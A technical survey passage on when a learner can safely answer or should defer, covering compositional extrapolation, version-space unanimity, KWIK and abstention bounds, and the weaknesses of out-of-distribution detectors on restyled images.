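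In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly which combinations additive structure determines. One of their examples is Waterbirds, a set of images of water birds or land birds against water or land. They assume that the logarithm of an image's probability, given its bird and background, is the sum of a term for the bird, a term for the background, and a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Under that assumption, any three of the four combinations of bird and background determine the fourth.

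In a table with *d* rows and *d* columns, the first row and first column determine every other cell. Together they contain 2*d* − 1 of the *d*² cells, or 19 of 100 when *d* is 10. When the known cells are scattered, the learner can link any two that share a row or column. Each connected group determines every cell where one of its rows meets one of its columns, and cells outside these blocks remain undetermined. The table below has two such groups.

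| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | known | known | open | open |
| Sketch | known | settled | open | open |
| Painting | open | open | known | known |
| Cartoon | open | open | known | settled |

A hypothesis could add 10 to the numbers for photo and sketch and subtract 10 from those for cat and dog. No known or settled cell would change, but the score for a photo of a horse would rise by 10. One label in any open cell would join the two groups, which would rule out this kind of shift and settle all 16 cells.

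Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, observed this effect of a single link in trained networks. The networks learned facts about invented worlds in which each relation is a fixed displacement from one entity to another. In one experiment, relation *z* always equaled relation *x* followed by relation *y*, but the training facts about *z* involved a separate set of entities, so they did not determine this law. Rydel then added one fact that joined the two ends of a known *x*-then-*y* path. After 2,000 more passes through the data, networks with two or three layers answered every withheld question about *z* correctly, and one-layer networks answered 77.4% correctly. Identical networks without the extra fact scored between 2.6% and 10.9%. A network may need long training to learn the answers that the added fact determines.

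Real images fit the additive assumption less closely. Mahajan and colleagues removed one Waterbirds group at a time from the training data and measured accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst. Their additive method averaged 78.7%, compared with 43.0% for standard training. On NICO++, which has 360 groups, the figures were 40.3% and 35.3%.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, trained image generators on pictures of two balls at various heights, but left out all pictures with both balls in the upper half. A generator that produced one image per ball and added them could draw both balls in the upper half, but an unrestricted generator could not. Lachapelle and colleagues stress that two generators can represent the two heights separately and match on all the training pictures, yet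 still differ on new ones, unless something restricts how they combine the parts. Adding the images also cannot represent one ball hiding another.

When parts interact, the learner needs more data, but often still only a small share of the combinations. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu et al., 2026) proves a general result for models in which attributes shift the probabilities of hidden concepts. Ten treatments that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations. If the treatments contribute separately, 11 observations, the untreated case and each treatment alone, determine all the rest. If pairs can also interact, the learner must also see all 45 pairs, and the resulting 56 observations determine the other 968.

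This does not help with a part the learner has never met. If the first table had a third row for paintings, with no scores, both cells in that row would be open. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) reports tests of this difference on simulated charged particles. On new mixtures of familiar charges, two models that apply a shared law to each particle scored 0.90 and 0.98, while an unstructured model scored 0.47, which is chance level. When the researchers reversed the sign of a charge, only the model that treated charge as a separate factor passed. The other shared-law model had learned a law that worked for the charges in its training data, but those data did not determine how the law should extend to other charges.

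### Styles that every rule ignores

A sketch is a new part for a learner trained only on photographs, so additive structure alone cannot determine its score. Its label can still be determined if every hypothesis consistent with the training data ignores style. A style shift leaves the correct label unchanged by definition, but this does not guarantee that every such hypothesis ignores style.

One way to ensure this is to leave style-dependent rules out of the hypothesis set. If a program reduces every picture to an outline before the learner receives it, no rule can depend on colour or texture, but the learner can no longer tell a lemon from a lime. The other way is to use data to eliminate the rules that depend on style, but this works only up to a point. The next table shows how three rules label an animal with a dog's shape.

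| Rule | Photo | Sketch | Painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog in every style" | dog | dog | dog |
| "Dog in photos only" | dog | cat | cat |
| "Dog except in paintings" | dog | dog | cat |

All three rules are consistent with the training photographs. One labelled sketch of a dog eliminates "dog in photos only". If the set contained only the first two rules, the remaining rule would then determine how paintings are labelled, although the learner has never seen one. If the set also contains the third rule, the two remaining rules disagree about paintings, and no number of photographs and sketches can change that. A labelled painting would eliminate the third rule, but a rule with an exception for cartoons could take its place.

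Yi and colleagues make the same point formally. If nothing links the effect of an unseen attribute to the effects of the seen ones, a model can behave in any way on the unseen attribute and still match all the data. Data on two styles therefore determine how a model behaves on a third only if the hypothesis set contains no rule that treats the third as an exception.

A neural network could behave as if it followed the rule "dog except in paintings", even though nobody would deliberately write such a rule. For example, it might rely on fur texture in photographs and clean outlines in sketches, then fail on a painting that has neither. Training on more styles eliminates many style-dependent rules but not all of them, which is consistent with the CLIP results described earlier, where extra styles helped only partly with a new one.

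A style can also affect the scores without affecting a decision based on them. In the additive table, a learner that has never seen a painting cannot determine the score of a painted cat or a painted dog. It can still determine that the cat's score is 3 higher, because both scores include the same unknown number for paintings, which cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

### Concepts with only one extension

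The researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term *concept extrapolation* for extending a concept to situations where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. He gives examples in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. A car painted a new colour is still a car, with no serious alternative. The concept of energy also had a clear successor when physics moved from Newton's theory to Einstein's. Temperature, however, has at least two successors: the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and the feeling of hot or cold.

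According to Armstrong, an everyday concept is most likely to have a single extension when it approximates something exact, as often happens in physics. Human values may not approximate anything exact. Armstrong's mathematical framework for comparing old and new descriptions of the world is so general that it is easy to construct examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. Armstrong therefore thinks that finding out how often concepts extend well will mainly require experiments.

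One of Armstrong's examples shows how unlabelled data can help. Each training image has one handwritten digit above another. Two zeros have the label "zero" and two ones have the label "one". People see two possible rules, reading the top digit or reading the bottom one, but hundreds of others fit, because any curve of either digit is enough to separate the classes. If the learner receives many unlabelled images of a zero above a one or a one above a zero, it can detect that the two digits vary separately while the parts of each digit stay together. These images show which disagreements will arise in practice, so the learner can treat all the rules that use some part of the top digit as one, even though unlabelled images eliminate no hypotheses.

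The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that some feature of the world is always new. The record of Bitcoin transactions, for instance, grows longer almost every day. One hypothesis could be that Filan wants a high bank balance until that record reaches a certain length and a low balance afterwards. This fits all the evidence so far, just as "dog except in paintings" fits every photograph and sketch. If the hypothesis set includes such rules, there is no prediction about tomorrow on which all the data-consistent hypotheses agree.

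Armstrong's answer was to ignore such sudden reversals unless something relevant has changed or the person's behaviour hints at a reversal. This in effect removes the exceptions from the hypothesis set, and it requires a judgement about what is relevant. Filan contrasted the longer record with a change that switched off everyone's consciousness, which would plainly matter. Both would be new to the learner, and Armstrong acknowledged that telling them apart takes human judgement.

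## What the unanimity rule guarantees and how often it must defer

The unanimity rule never gives a wrong answer on any input, however strange, provided that the hypothesis set contains the true hypothesis and every training label is correct. But a system that always deferred would never be wrong either, so the rule's usefulness depends on its *coverage*, the share of inputs it answers. Coverage depends on where the inputs come from and can range from nearly all inputs to none.

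### Why a settled answer is never wrong

The proof has three steps:

1. The true rule is in the hypothesis set. This is the realizability assumption.
2. Every training label is correct, so the true rule fits all the training data and belongs to the version space.
3. All the rules in the version space give a settled input the same label. The true rule is one of them, so that label is correct.

None of these steps depends on how the training inputs or the new input were chosen, so the guarantee holds even if the new input comes from an adversary who knows exactly how the learner works. Most guarantees in machine learning are weaker in this respect, because they assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training inputs.

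A single wrong label can invalidate the second step. Suppose Aldo, from the water-sport example, enjoys every sunny day. Day C was sunny and warm with a light wind, but someone records it as a "no". That label eliminates "sunny", and the three remaining hypotheses all require a strong wind. The learner will then answer "no" for every day with a light wind, including the sunny ones, without asking anyone.

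El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no learner can extend this certainty to a disputed input. Whichever label the learner gives, some hypothesis consistent with the training data gives the opposite one. If that hypothesis were the true rule, the learner could have received the same data and given the same answer, which would have been wrong. The unanimity rule therefore has the highest coverage of any method guaranteed never to err, whatever the true rule and the source of the inputs.

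Their result also helps systems that defer for other reasons. A common method for linear classifiers defers on inputs close to the dividing line. El-Yaniv and Wiener improved its balance of errors and coverage by letting it defer only on disputed inputs. Under the same two assumptions, a novelty detector could stop deferring on settled inputs without making more errors.

Coverage has no comparable guarantee. The hypotheses consistent with Aldo's four training days agree on 40 of the 96 possible days. The learner could answer every day if he lived somewhere that was always cold and rainy, but it would have to defer if he lived somewhere that was always cold and sunny, at least until someone gave it another label.

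### When an adversary chooses the inputs

The "Knows What It Knows" framework of Li and colleagues, or KWIK for short, covers the worst case. Its protocol is as follows:

1. The environment picks the true rule from a hypothesis set that the learner also knows.
2. In each round, the environment picks an input. It can use everything that has happened so far to make the choice as awkward as possible.
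3. The learner answers or defers. An answer must be correct or, if labels are numbers, within a tolerance ε. One bad answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ.
4. If the learner defers, it observes the label, possibly with noise.

The learner succeeds if its total number of deferrals stays below a fixed limit, however long the run.

If the hypothesis set H is finite and contains the true hypothesis, and the labels have no noise, the unanimity rule defers at most |H| − 1 times. Whenever it defers, at least two surviving hypotheses disagree, so the label it then receives eliminates at least one of them. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so after |H| − 1 deferrals it is the only one left and the rule no longer defers.

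Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one regular customer starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict whether a given group will fight. With 20 customers, there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner needs to defer at most 379 times. An owner who simply memorized the outcome for each group might have to defer on all 2²⁰ groups, more than a million.

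Sometimes |H| − 1 is the best possible limit on deferrals. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, describe a set in which each hypothesis accepts exactly one input. A four-digit padlock has this structure, since any of its 10,000 codes could be the one that opens it. Until the learner has seen the right code, it can't rule out any untested one, so it may have to defer 9,999 times. A learner that always guessed "no" would make one mistake.

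Lists of requirements, like Aldo's, have the same problem. According to Li and colleagues, a learner with *n* yes-or-no attributes may need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) deferrals. To see why, take the 20 pairs of attributes from the earlier boundary example, but let the environment present inputs that have exactly one attribute from each pair, labelling all of them "no". There are 2²⁰ such inputs, and each one is disputed when it arrives:

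- The hypothesis that requires exactly the new input's 20 attributes accepts it. This hypothesis fits the earlier labels, because every earlier input lacks at least one of those attributes.
- The hypothesis that requires all 40 attributes rejects it, and also fits the earlier labels.

The learner must therefore defer more than a million times. If mistakes were allowed, it could answer "no" instead of deferring, and it would make at most 41 mistakes in any run.

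An infinite hypothesis set can require fewer deferrals than a finite one. In the road example, each deferral reveals a road cost that the learner could not work out from earlier ones. Because each road is described by three numbers, this can happen at most three times. By contrast, suppose each hypothesis accepts the numbers above some cutoff between 0 and 1. The environment can always pick a number between the largest one known to be rejected and the smallest one known to be accepted, forcing the learner to defer every time, without limit.

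Noise increases the number of deferrals. To estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, Li and colleagues' method defers 185 times. One deferral would be enough if the learner could observe the probability directly. For weighted sums of *d* numbers, noise raises the limit from *d* deferrals to roughly *d*³/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed error.

### When inputs come from a fixed source

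Few sources of inputs are as hostile as the KWIK environment. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a milder case, in which the training inputs and the new inputs are independent random draws from the same distribution. They kept the assumptions of realizability and correct labels. If the hypothesis set is finite and the learner has *m* training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

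If there are fewer possible inputs than hypotheses, the number of inputs can replace |H|. Aldo's problem has 973 hypotheses but only 96 possible days. With 1,000 randomly drawn training days, the learner would have a 95% chance of covering at least 93% of future days. With 100 training days, the guaranteed coverage falls to 30%.

The proof covers every group of hypotheses that disagree among themselves on more than a share ε of the inputs. The hypotheses in such a group can all fit the training data only if all *m* training inputs fall outside the region where they disagree, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*. There are at most 2^|H| groups, so the probability that all the hypotheses in any such group fit the data is at most 2^|H| × (1 − ε)^*m*. Setting a slightly larger expression, 2^|H| × e^(−ε*m*), equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

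The unanimity rule may defer on many more inputs than an ordinary learner would get wrong. A learner that answers every input with any one consistent hypothesis has an error rate of at most (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/*m*, again with probability 1 − δ. For Aldo's 973 hypotheses and 1,000 training days, that is about 1%. To avoid those errors, the unanimity rule might defer on as many as 7% of days. The bound on deferrals grows with |H|, while the bound on errors grows only with ln |H|, and a better proof could not remove this difference. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed cases with 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 examples in which the unanimity rule has at least a 5% chance of deferring on at least 12.5% of inputs.

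The unanimity rule may have no coverage at all when the hypothesis set is infinite. In one example, the hypotheses are linear classifiers in the plane, and the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other, with positives on the right arc and negatives on the left. For any new point on the right arc, one line passes just to its left and another just to its right, cutting it off from its neighbours. Both lines separate the training points correctly, but they classify the new point differently. The same is true on the left arc, so the rule has zero coverage no matter how many training examples it has.

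Yet this problem is easy for a learner that can tolerate a few errors. The number of examples it needs depends on the hypothesis set's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way, which is 3 for lines in the plane. After 10,000 examples, there is a 95% probability that every line that fits them has an error rate below 0.7%, but the unanimity rule would still defer on every new input.

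The result depends on the shape of the arcs. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that if the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians (bell-shaped clusters), coverage does approach 100%. Only the outermost training points of each class affect which inputs are settled, and random draws from such clusters have few outermost points. With *d* dimensions, *m* training examples and a fixed confidence level, the share of deferrals is at most on the order of (log *m*)^(*d*²)/*m*. In two dimensions, this expression is about 4% for a million examples. In ten dimensions, it stays above 1 until *m* is around 10²⁸¹, so the theorem gives no practical assurance there.

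All these results concern new inputs from the training distribution. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) extends the analysis to inputs from a different distribution. It bounds the proportion of those inputs for which a learner can guarantee its answers. The cases it covers include linear classifiers when both distributions are log-concave, as Gaussians are. Such bounds need assumptions about both distributions.

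### When unfamiliar inputs arrive among ordinary ones

A system in use will probably receive mostly ordinary inputs and some strange ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that receives all the new inputs, without labels, before answering any of them. The training inputs come from a fixed distribution, while the new ones can be arbitrary. The true rule is in the hypothesis set and does not change.

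The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches for another hypothesis that agrees closely with the classifier on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs, and defers wherever the two differ. It repeats this search until it finds no more such hypotheses. Like the unanimity rule, it looks for disagreement between hypotheses, but it ignores disagreements that affect only a few of the new inputs.

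Suppose each hypothesis accepts the numbers in some interval, and every training example is negative. A short interval could fit in any gap between the examples, so the unanimity rule must defer on every new number. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a learner can defer less often if it tolerates up to *k* errors. It defers on the new numbers in any gap that contains more than *k* of them and answers "no" on the rest. The true interval must lie within one gap, so the learner makes at most *k* errors.

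For a hypothesis class of VC dimension *d*, with *n* ordinary inputs and *n* new ones, Rejectron's error rate on the new inputs plus its deferral rate on the ordinary ones is at most about √(*d*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. For *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000, this is 1%. If the new inputs came from the training distribution, an ordinary learner could achieve an error rate of about *d*/*n*, or 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some loss on the order of √(*d*/*n*) is unavoidable.

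No fixed limit on deferrals can hold for the new inputs, because a learner should sometimes defer on most of them. The deferral rate on new inputs can exceed the rate on ordinary inputs by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap, in which case any deferral rate satisfies the bound.

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) considered a learner that receives *T* inputs one at a time and either labels or defers on each. Each input is either drawn at random from a fixed distribution or injected by an adversary. The learner never finds out which, but it always receives the correct label afterwards. Every wrong answer counts against it, while a deferral counts only if the input was a random draw.

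Under this scoring, the unanimity rule makes no mistakes on the cutoff problem and has at most about 2 log *T* charged deferrals on average, or about 28 in a million rounds. An ordinary number is disputed only if it is closer to the cutoff than every earlier number on its side. The chance of this is at most 2/*i* for the *i*th ordinary number, and these chances add up to about 2 log *T*. Injected numbers can't raise these chances, because their correct labels can only narrow the disputed range.

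For many other hypothesis sets, the unanimity rule still defers too often. The relevant measure is the *star number* *s*, the largest number of inputs that can be chosen so that, for each one, some hypothesis differs from a fixed base hypothesis on that input but not on the others. Goel and colleagues cite a result that charged deferrals are at most *s* log *T* if *s* is finite, but can grow in proportion to *T* if *s* is infinite. Cutoffs have a star number of 2, while intervals have an infinite one because a tiny interval can contain any one of infinitely many inputs and exclude the rest.

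A learner that is allowed some mistakes can avoid this. If the true rule accepts up to *d* separate intervals, Goel and colleagues suggest answering whenever the nearest labelled numbers on both sides have the same label. Each mistake reveals a new interval or gap, so the learner makes at most 2*d* mistakes. Its charged deferrals grow only with log *T*.

They also gave a general method for a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs exactly. The learner computes the size of the version space each possible label would leave, where size is the probability that the surviving hypotheses could give every combination of labels to a few fresh random inputs. It defers if both labels would leave a large version space. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the larger one, so a mistake shrinks the version space considerably. The expected number of mistakes is at most about *d*²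 log *T*, and the expected number of charged deferrals is at most 6*d*.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced the limit on mistakes to the order of *d* log *T* and the limit on deferrals to 2. For *d* = 10 and *T* = 1 million rounds, the limits fall from about 1,400 mistakes and 60 deferrals to 480 mistakes and 2 deferrals.

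A learner that does not know the distribution can do much worse. Edelman and Goel proved that, for some hypothesis sets with a VC dimension of only 1, every such learner's mistakes and charged deferrals total at least order √*T* in expectation. In their construction, each hypothesis is a path from the root of a tree to a leaf, and a node is positive if it is on the path. The rounds form about √*T* blocks. In each block, the learner sees random children of one node on the true path, and only one child in √*T* is positive. One block, picked at random, contains the ordinary inputs, but nothing distinguishes it from the others.

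A deferral in any round therefore has about a 1/√*T* chance of counting against the learner. Until the positive child appears, which in many blocks never happens, the learner's best guess is "negative", and that guess is also wrong about once in √*T* rounds. Whether the learner defers or guesses, its total penalty is on the order of √*T*.

Blanchard and colleagues then worked out the full trade-off for an adversary that fixes its injections in advance. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can limit its mistakes to the order of *T*^α and its expected charged deferrals to the order of *dT*^(1−α), and no learner can do better on every hypothesis set. In a million rounds, ignoring constants, a learner could make 1,000 mistakes and 1,000*d* deferrals, or 100 mistakes and 10,000*d* deferrals. For an adversary that reacts to the learner, they obtained similar growth rates for linear classifiers in *p* dimensions,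 with an extra factor of *p*⁵ log⁵ *T*. Even in two dimensions, this factor is about 16 million when *T* is a million, so the bound is informative only for far longer runs.

The methods that improve on the unanimity rule can make mistakes. They also need someone to tell them the correct label after they answer, because they learn from those mistakes. The unanimity rule needs labels only when it defers, which is when a human is already looking at the case.

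### Allowing a fixed number of mistakes

Even when an adversary chooses every input, allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of deferrals. Sayedi and colleagues proved that a learner with a finite hypothesis set H that may make up to *k* mistakes needs at most (*k* + 1)|H|^(1/(*k*+1)) deferrals, provided that some hypothesis in H is always correct and the learner sees the correct label after every round. The next table shows the limits for a million hypotheses.

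| Mistakes allowed | Most deferrals needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 20 | 0 |

With one mistake allowed, the learner counts how many surviving hypotheses support each label. If fewer than 1,000 support the minority label, it predicts the majority label, and otherwise it defers. Each deferral eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner defers at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses survive, and the learner can then follow the strict unanimity rule with fewer than 1,000 further deferrals. With 20 mistakes allowed, it can always follow the majority, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the hypotheses.

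The limit applies to the number of mistakes, not their severity. An adversary or bad luck could put the one permitted mistake on the input where it does the most harm. The relaxation is therefore better suited to a system whose mistakes are all about equally harmful, such as a spam filter, than to one that could do something irreversible.

### When labels are noisy or no hypothesis is exactly right

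When labels contain random errors, a learner can't discard a hypothesis because of a single conflicting label. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, adapted the unanimity rule for cutoffs to this case. The learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, and each label is wrong with the same probability η < 1/2. Before removing any cutoffs, the learner collects a batch of labels from the middle of the disputed range. It then removes only those that make clearly more errors than the best cutoff.

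In expectation, at most one answer differs from the true cutoff's. The limit on charged deferrals grows with log² *T* instead of log *T*, with large constants. If 10% of labels are wrong, Heinzler's bound for a million rounds is about 28,000 charged deferrals, compared with about 28 when every label is correct.

When the true rule is not in the hypothesis set, the setting is called *agnostic*. Balsubramani (2015) points out in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that KWIK's ban on mistakes then no longer makes sense, so an agnostic version has to relax it. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) did this for classification in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* by assuming that the true rule differs from some hypothesis on at most *l* inputs.

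They proved that a learner that must make fewer than *l* mistakes may have to defer without limit, even if the set contains only one hypothesis and every input is therefore settled. Any new input could be one of the exceptions, and a correct prediction on one input is no evidence about the next. The learner can make all *l* mistakes if it always follows its only hypothesis, so it has to keep deferring to guarantee fewer.

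The total number of mistakes and deferrals again has a finite limit if the learner may make *k* mistakes, where *k* is at least the number of exceptions, *l*. The total is then at most e(*k* + 1)|H|^(1/(*k*+1−*l*)). With a million hypotheses and two exceptions, this limit is about 8 million if the learner may make two mistakes and about 516 if it may make five.

Goldwasser and colleagues found a similar limit in their setting. If the best hypothesis is wrong on a share η of both the training inputs and the new ones, no learner can guarantee that errors and deferrals together stay below the order of √η. A hypothesis set whose best member is wrong 1% of the time could lead to combined errors and deferrals on the order of 10%.

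Heinzler describes later work by El-Yaniv and Wiener that keeps the unanimity rule but changes its guarantee. The learner keeps every hypothesis whose error rate on the training data is close to the lowest, and answers only when all of these agree. With high probability, they include the best hypothesis in the full set, so each answer matches that hypothesis's answer, including when that hypothesis is wrong.

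## How novelty detectors score inputs and why they stop settled ones

The guarantees in the last section depend on a hypothesis set that contains the true rule or one close to it, but a novelty detector doesn't need such a set. It scores a new input by how far it is from the training inputs, whether or not the difference could affect the label, so it stops many settled inputs.

### Four novelty scores

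One approach is to fit a probability distribution to the training inputs and defer where its density is low. A common choice is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters:

p(*x*) = λ₁N(*x*; α₁, β₁) + … + λ_M N(*x*; α_M, β_M)

Each cluster has a weight λ, a centre α and a spread β. A nearest-neighbour detector fits no distribution and scores a new input by the distance to its *k*-th nearest training input.

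Distances between raw pixels say little about what a picture shows, so image detectors usually measure distance between *features*, the numbers that a trained network computes just before its output. The Mahalanobis distance does this class by class:

D(*x*) = the smallest value, over all classes *c*, of (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)

Here *e*(*x*) is the new input's features, μ_c is the average features of class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much features vary within a class. The formula multiplies by the inverse of Σ, so a difference counts more in a direction where members of a class vary little.

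The fourth kind of score comes from a one-class boundary, which encloses the training inputs without separating them into classes. Deep SVDD, a widely used version, trains a network to map the training inputs into the smallest possible sphere. The score is a new input's distance from the centre, and the detector defers on any input mapped outside the sphere.

A designer can set the threshold at a percentile of the scores for familiar inputs held out from training. If the score is a distance and the threshold is its 95th percentile, the detector will stop about 5% of familiar inputs. This fixes the false-alarm rate only for inputs that resemble the training data. It doesn't limit how many restyled inputs the detector stops or how many wrong answers it lets through.

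### The scores on four training points

The training set from the section on linear classifiers has positives at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and negatives at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Every consistent linear classifier labels (10, 0) positive, but they disagree on (0, 3). The next table gives both points' scores, with the coordinates as features.

| Score | (10, 0), settled | (0, 3), disputed | Which the detector stops first |
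|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training point | 9.06 | 2.24 | (10, 0) |
| Density of one Gaussian fitted to all four points | 3 × 10⁻²³ | 0.0018 | (10, 0) |
| Mahalanobis distance to nearest class | 810 | 18 | (10, 0) |
| Distance from centre of smallest enclosing circle | 10 | 3 | (10, 0) |

(The Mahalanobis figures include a standard correction. The points in each class all have the same horizontal coordinate, so Σ has no inverse until something is added to the variances, here 0.1.)

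With a nearest-neighbour threshold of 5, the detector stops the settled point but answers on the disputed one, (0, 3). A threshold of 2 stops both, and no threshold stops only the disputed point.

Suppose we change the labels so that the two upper points are positive and the two lower ones negative. Now (0, 3) is settled as a positive and (10, 0) is disputed. The inputs have not moved, so the nearest-neighbour, density and circle scores are the same as before, and all three detectors still stop (10, 0) first. That order is correct for the new labels but was wrong for the original ones. A score that ignores labels cannot order these two inputs correctly in both cases.

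The Mahalanobis distance uses labels to compute the class averages and the covariance, but it also ranks (10, 0) first in both cases. Under the original labels, the horizontal coordinate separates the classes and varies little within them, so the formula magnifies horizontal distance. But moving further right from (1, 0) can only make a linear classifier's positive answer more secure.

### Familiar categories in new styles

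Researchers call the task of spotting inputs from a different source *out-of-distribution detection*. Early benchmarks typically treated one data set as familiar and a very different one as new, so the two groups differed in style as well as content. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) proposed a stricter test in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It requires a detector to accept familiar categories in new styles and reject only new categories.

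In their digit benchmark, a network learns from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The detector must then accept digits from two other collections, one of them photographed house numbers, and reject images of other things, such as the letters in notMNIST. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random new one. A detector that guesses scores 50%.

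One method tested was the *maximum softmax probability*, the probability a classifier gives to its top label. It measures confidence rather than distance from the training data, but detection papers use it as a baseline. Its AUROC for telling letters from familiar digits was 88.8% when all the familiar digits came from MNIST, and 32.5% when the other two collections also counted as familiar. An AUROC below 50% means the method tended to rate letters as more familiar than digits.

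The older type of benchmark had hidden this problem. Yang, Zhou and Liu also built a score from the averages and spreads of the network's first-layer outputs, which capture an image's style and very little of its content. When only MNIST digits counted as familiar, this score reached 99.8% against the letters, so a detector could pass the older test without identifying what the images showed.

Their remedy was to subtract the style score from the full one:

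SEM(*x*) = log p(*x*) − log p(*x*ₙ)

Here *x* stands for all of an image's features and *x*ₙ for the style features alone. If style and content vary independently, the subtraction leaves only content. SEM's AUROC against the letters was 96.7% in the full test. It helped much less with photographs of objects, where its AUROC on one set of new categories was 74.7%, against 72.1% for the Mahalanobis distance.

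AUROC does not show how many correct classifications a detector rejects. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) measured this in *ImageNet-OOD*. They collected 31,807 images from 637 categories outside ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and chose them to resemble ImageNet photographs in style. They then set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of these images and counted how many correctly classified images from familiar categories it also rejected.

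| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Energy, which combines all of a classifier's raw outputs | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

The corruptions include changes in contrast and pixelation, and the renditions include cartoons, embroidery and sculptures. The classifier had labelled all these images correctly, so every rejection was unnecessary. Of 1,000 correctly classified renditions, the nearest-neighbour detector would send 831 to a human.

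Style does not explain all of this, because the two distance scores already rejected more than half of the ordinary photographs. The figures show that a detector can stop most of the unfamiliar inputs that a classifier handles well. However, a correct label from one network does not prove that an image is settled, since another network that fits the training data might label it differently.

In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's confidence almost unchanged at 98%. But a detector called ViM, which had rated the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-category images, rated the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6% of them. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also ran detectors on networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so the detectors should perform at chance, but they consistently treated blurred photographs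 as new and noisy ones as familiar.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Larger models have not removed the problem. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested nine detectors based on CLIP, the image-and-caption model. They divided ImageNet's categories into a familiar half and a new half, then added restyled and corrupted images to both. This is fairer than restyling only the familiar images, because style no longer indicates which half an image belongs to. AUROC still fell by 3.7 to 7.3 percentage points across the nine detectors, and the best one dropped from 81.0% to 75.1%.

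*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports more recent false-rejection rates. It follows the convention of the *OpenOOD v1.5* benchmark (2023), which still counts a blurry image of a dog as a dog. The false-rejection rate, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of familiar images that a detector rejects when its threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of new-category images. The energy score rejected 45.0% of familiar images when all of them were ordinary photographs from 200 ImageNet categories, and 80.3% when the familiar group also included images with changed appearance. In that second test, the rate was 77.1% for nearest-neighbour distance, 77.9% for maximum softmax probability and 82.9% for Mahalanobis distance.

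Detectors that examine an image's parts may do better. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a hard test in which every familiar image comes from a variant of ImageNet, such as renditions or sketches, and every new one is an original ImageNet photograph. A detector that relies on style will rank the two groups backwards. Existing methods had AUROCs of about 50% to 69%, while a detector that checks whether an image's components fit together reached about 80%. The full version processes about one image per second, compared with 89 for a simple CLIP baseline. A faster version reached an AUROC of 68.3%.

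*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) removes most style differences by taking its new concepts from ImageNet's validation images. Some of those images show things that fit none of the 1,000 categories, such as a cloud-filled sky labelled "wool". Because familiar and new images come from the same collection process, a detector has to rely more on what the images show.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

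Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not fix these failures. A distance score measures whether an input's features are far from the training features, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source.

For example, one network was trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on pictures of dogs. Its training didn't require it to separate dogs from cats, so its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

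Even when the features contain the relevant difference, a detector may give it too little weight. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from a particular set of new images, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of new images made the detector worse on others. A designer would therefore have to know what kind of novelty to expect.

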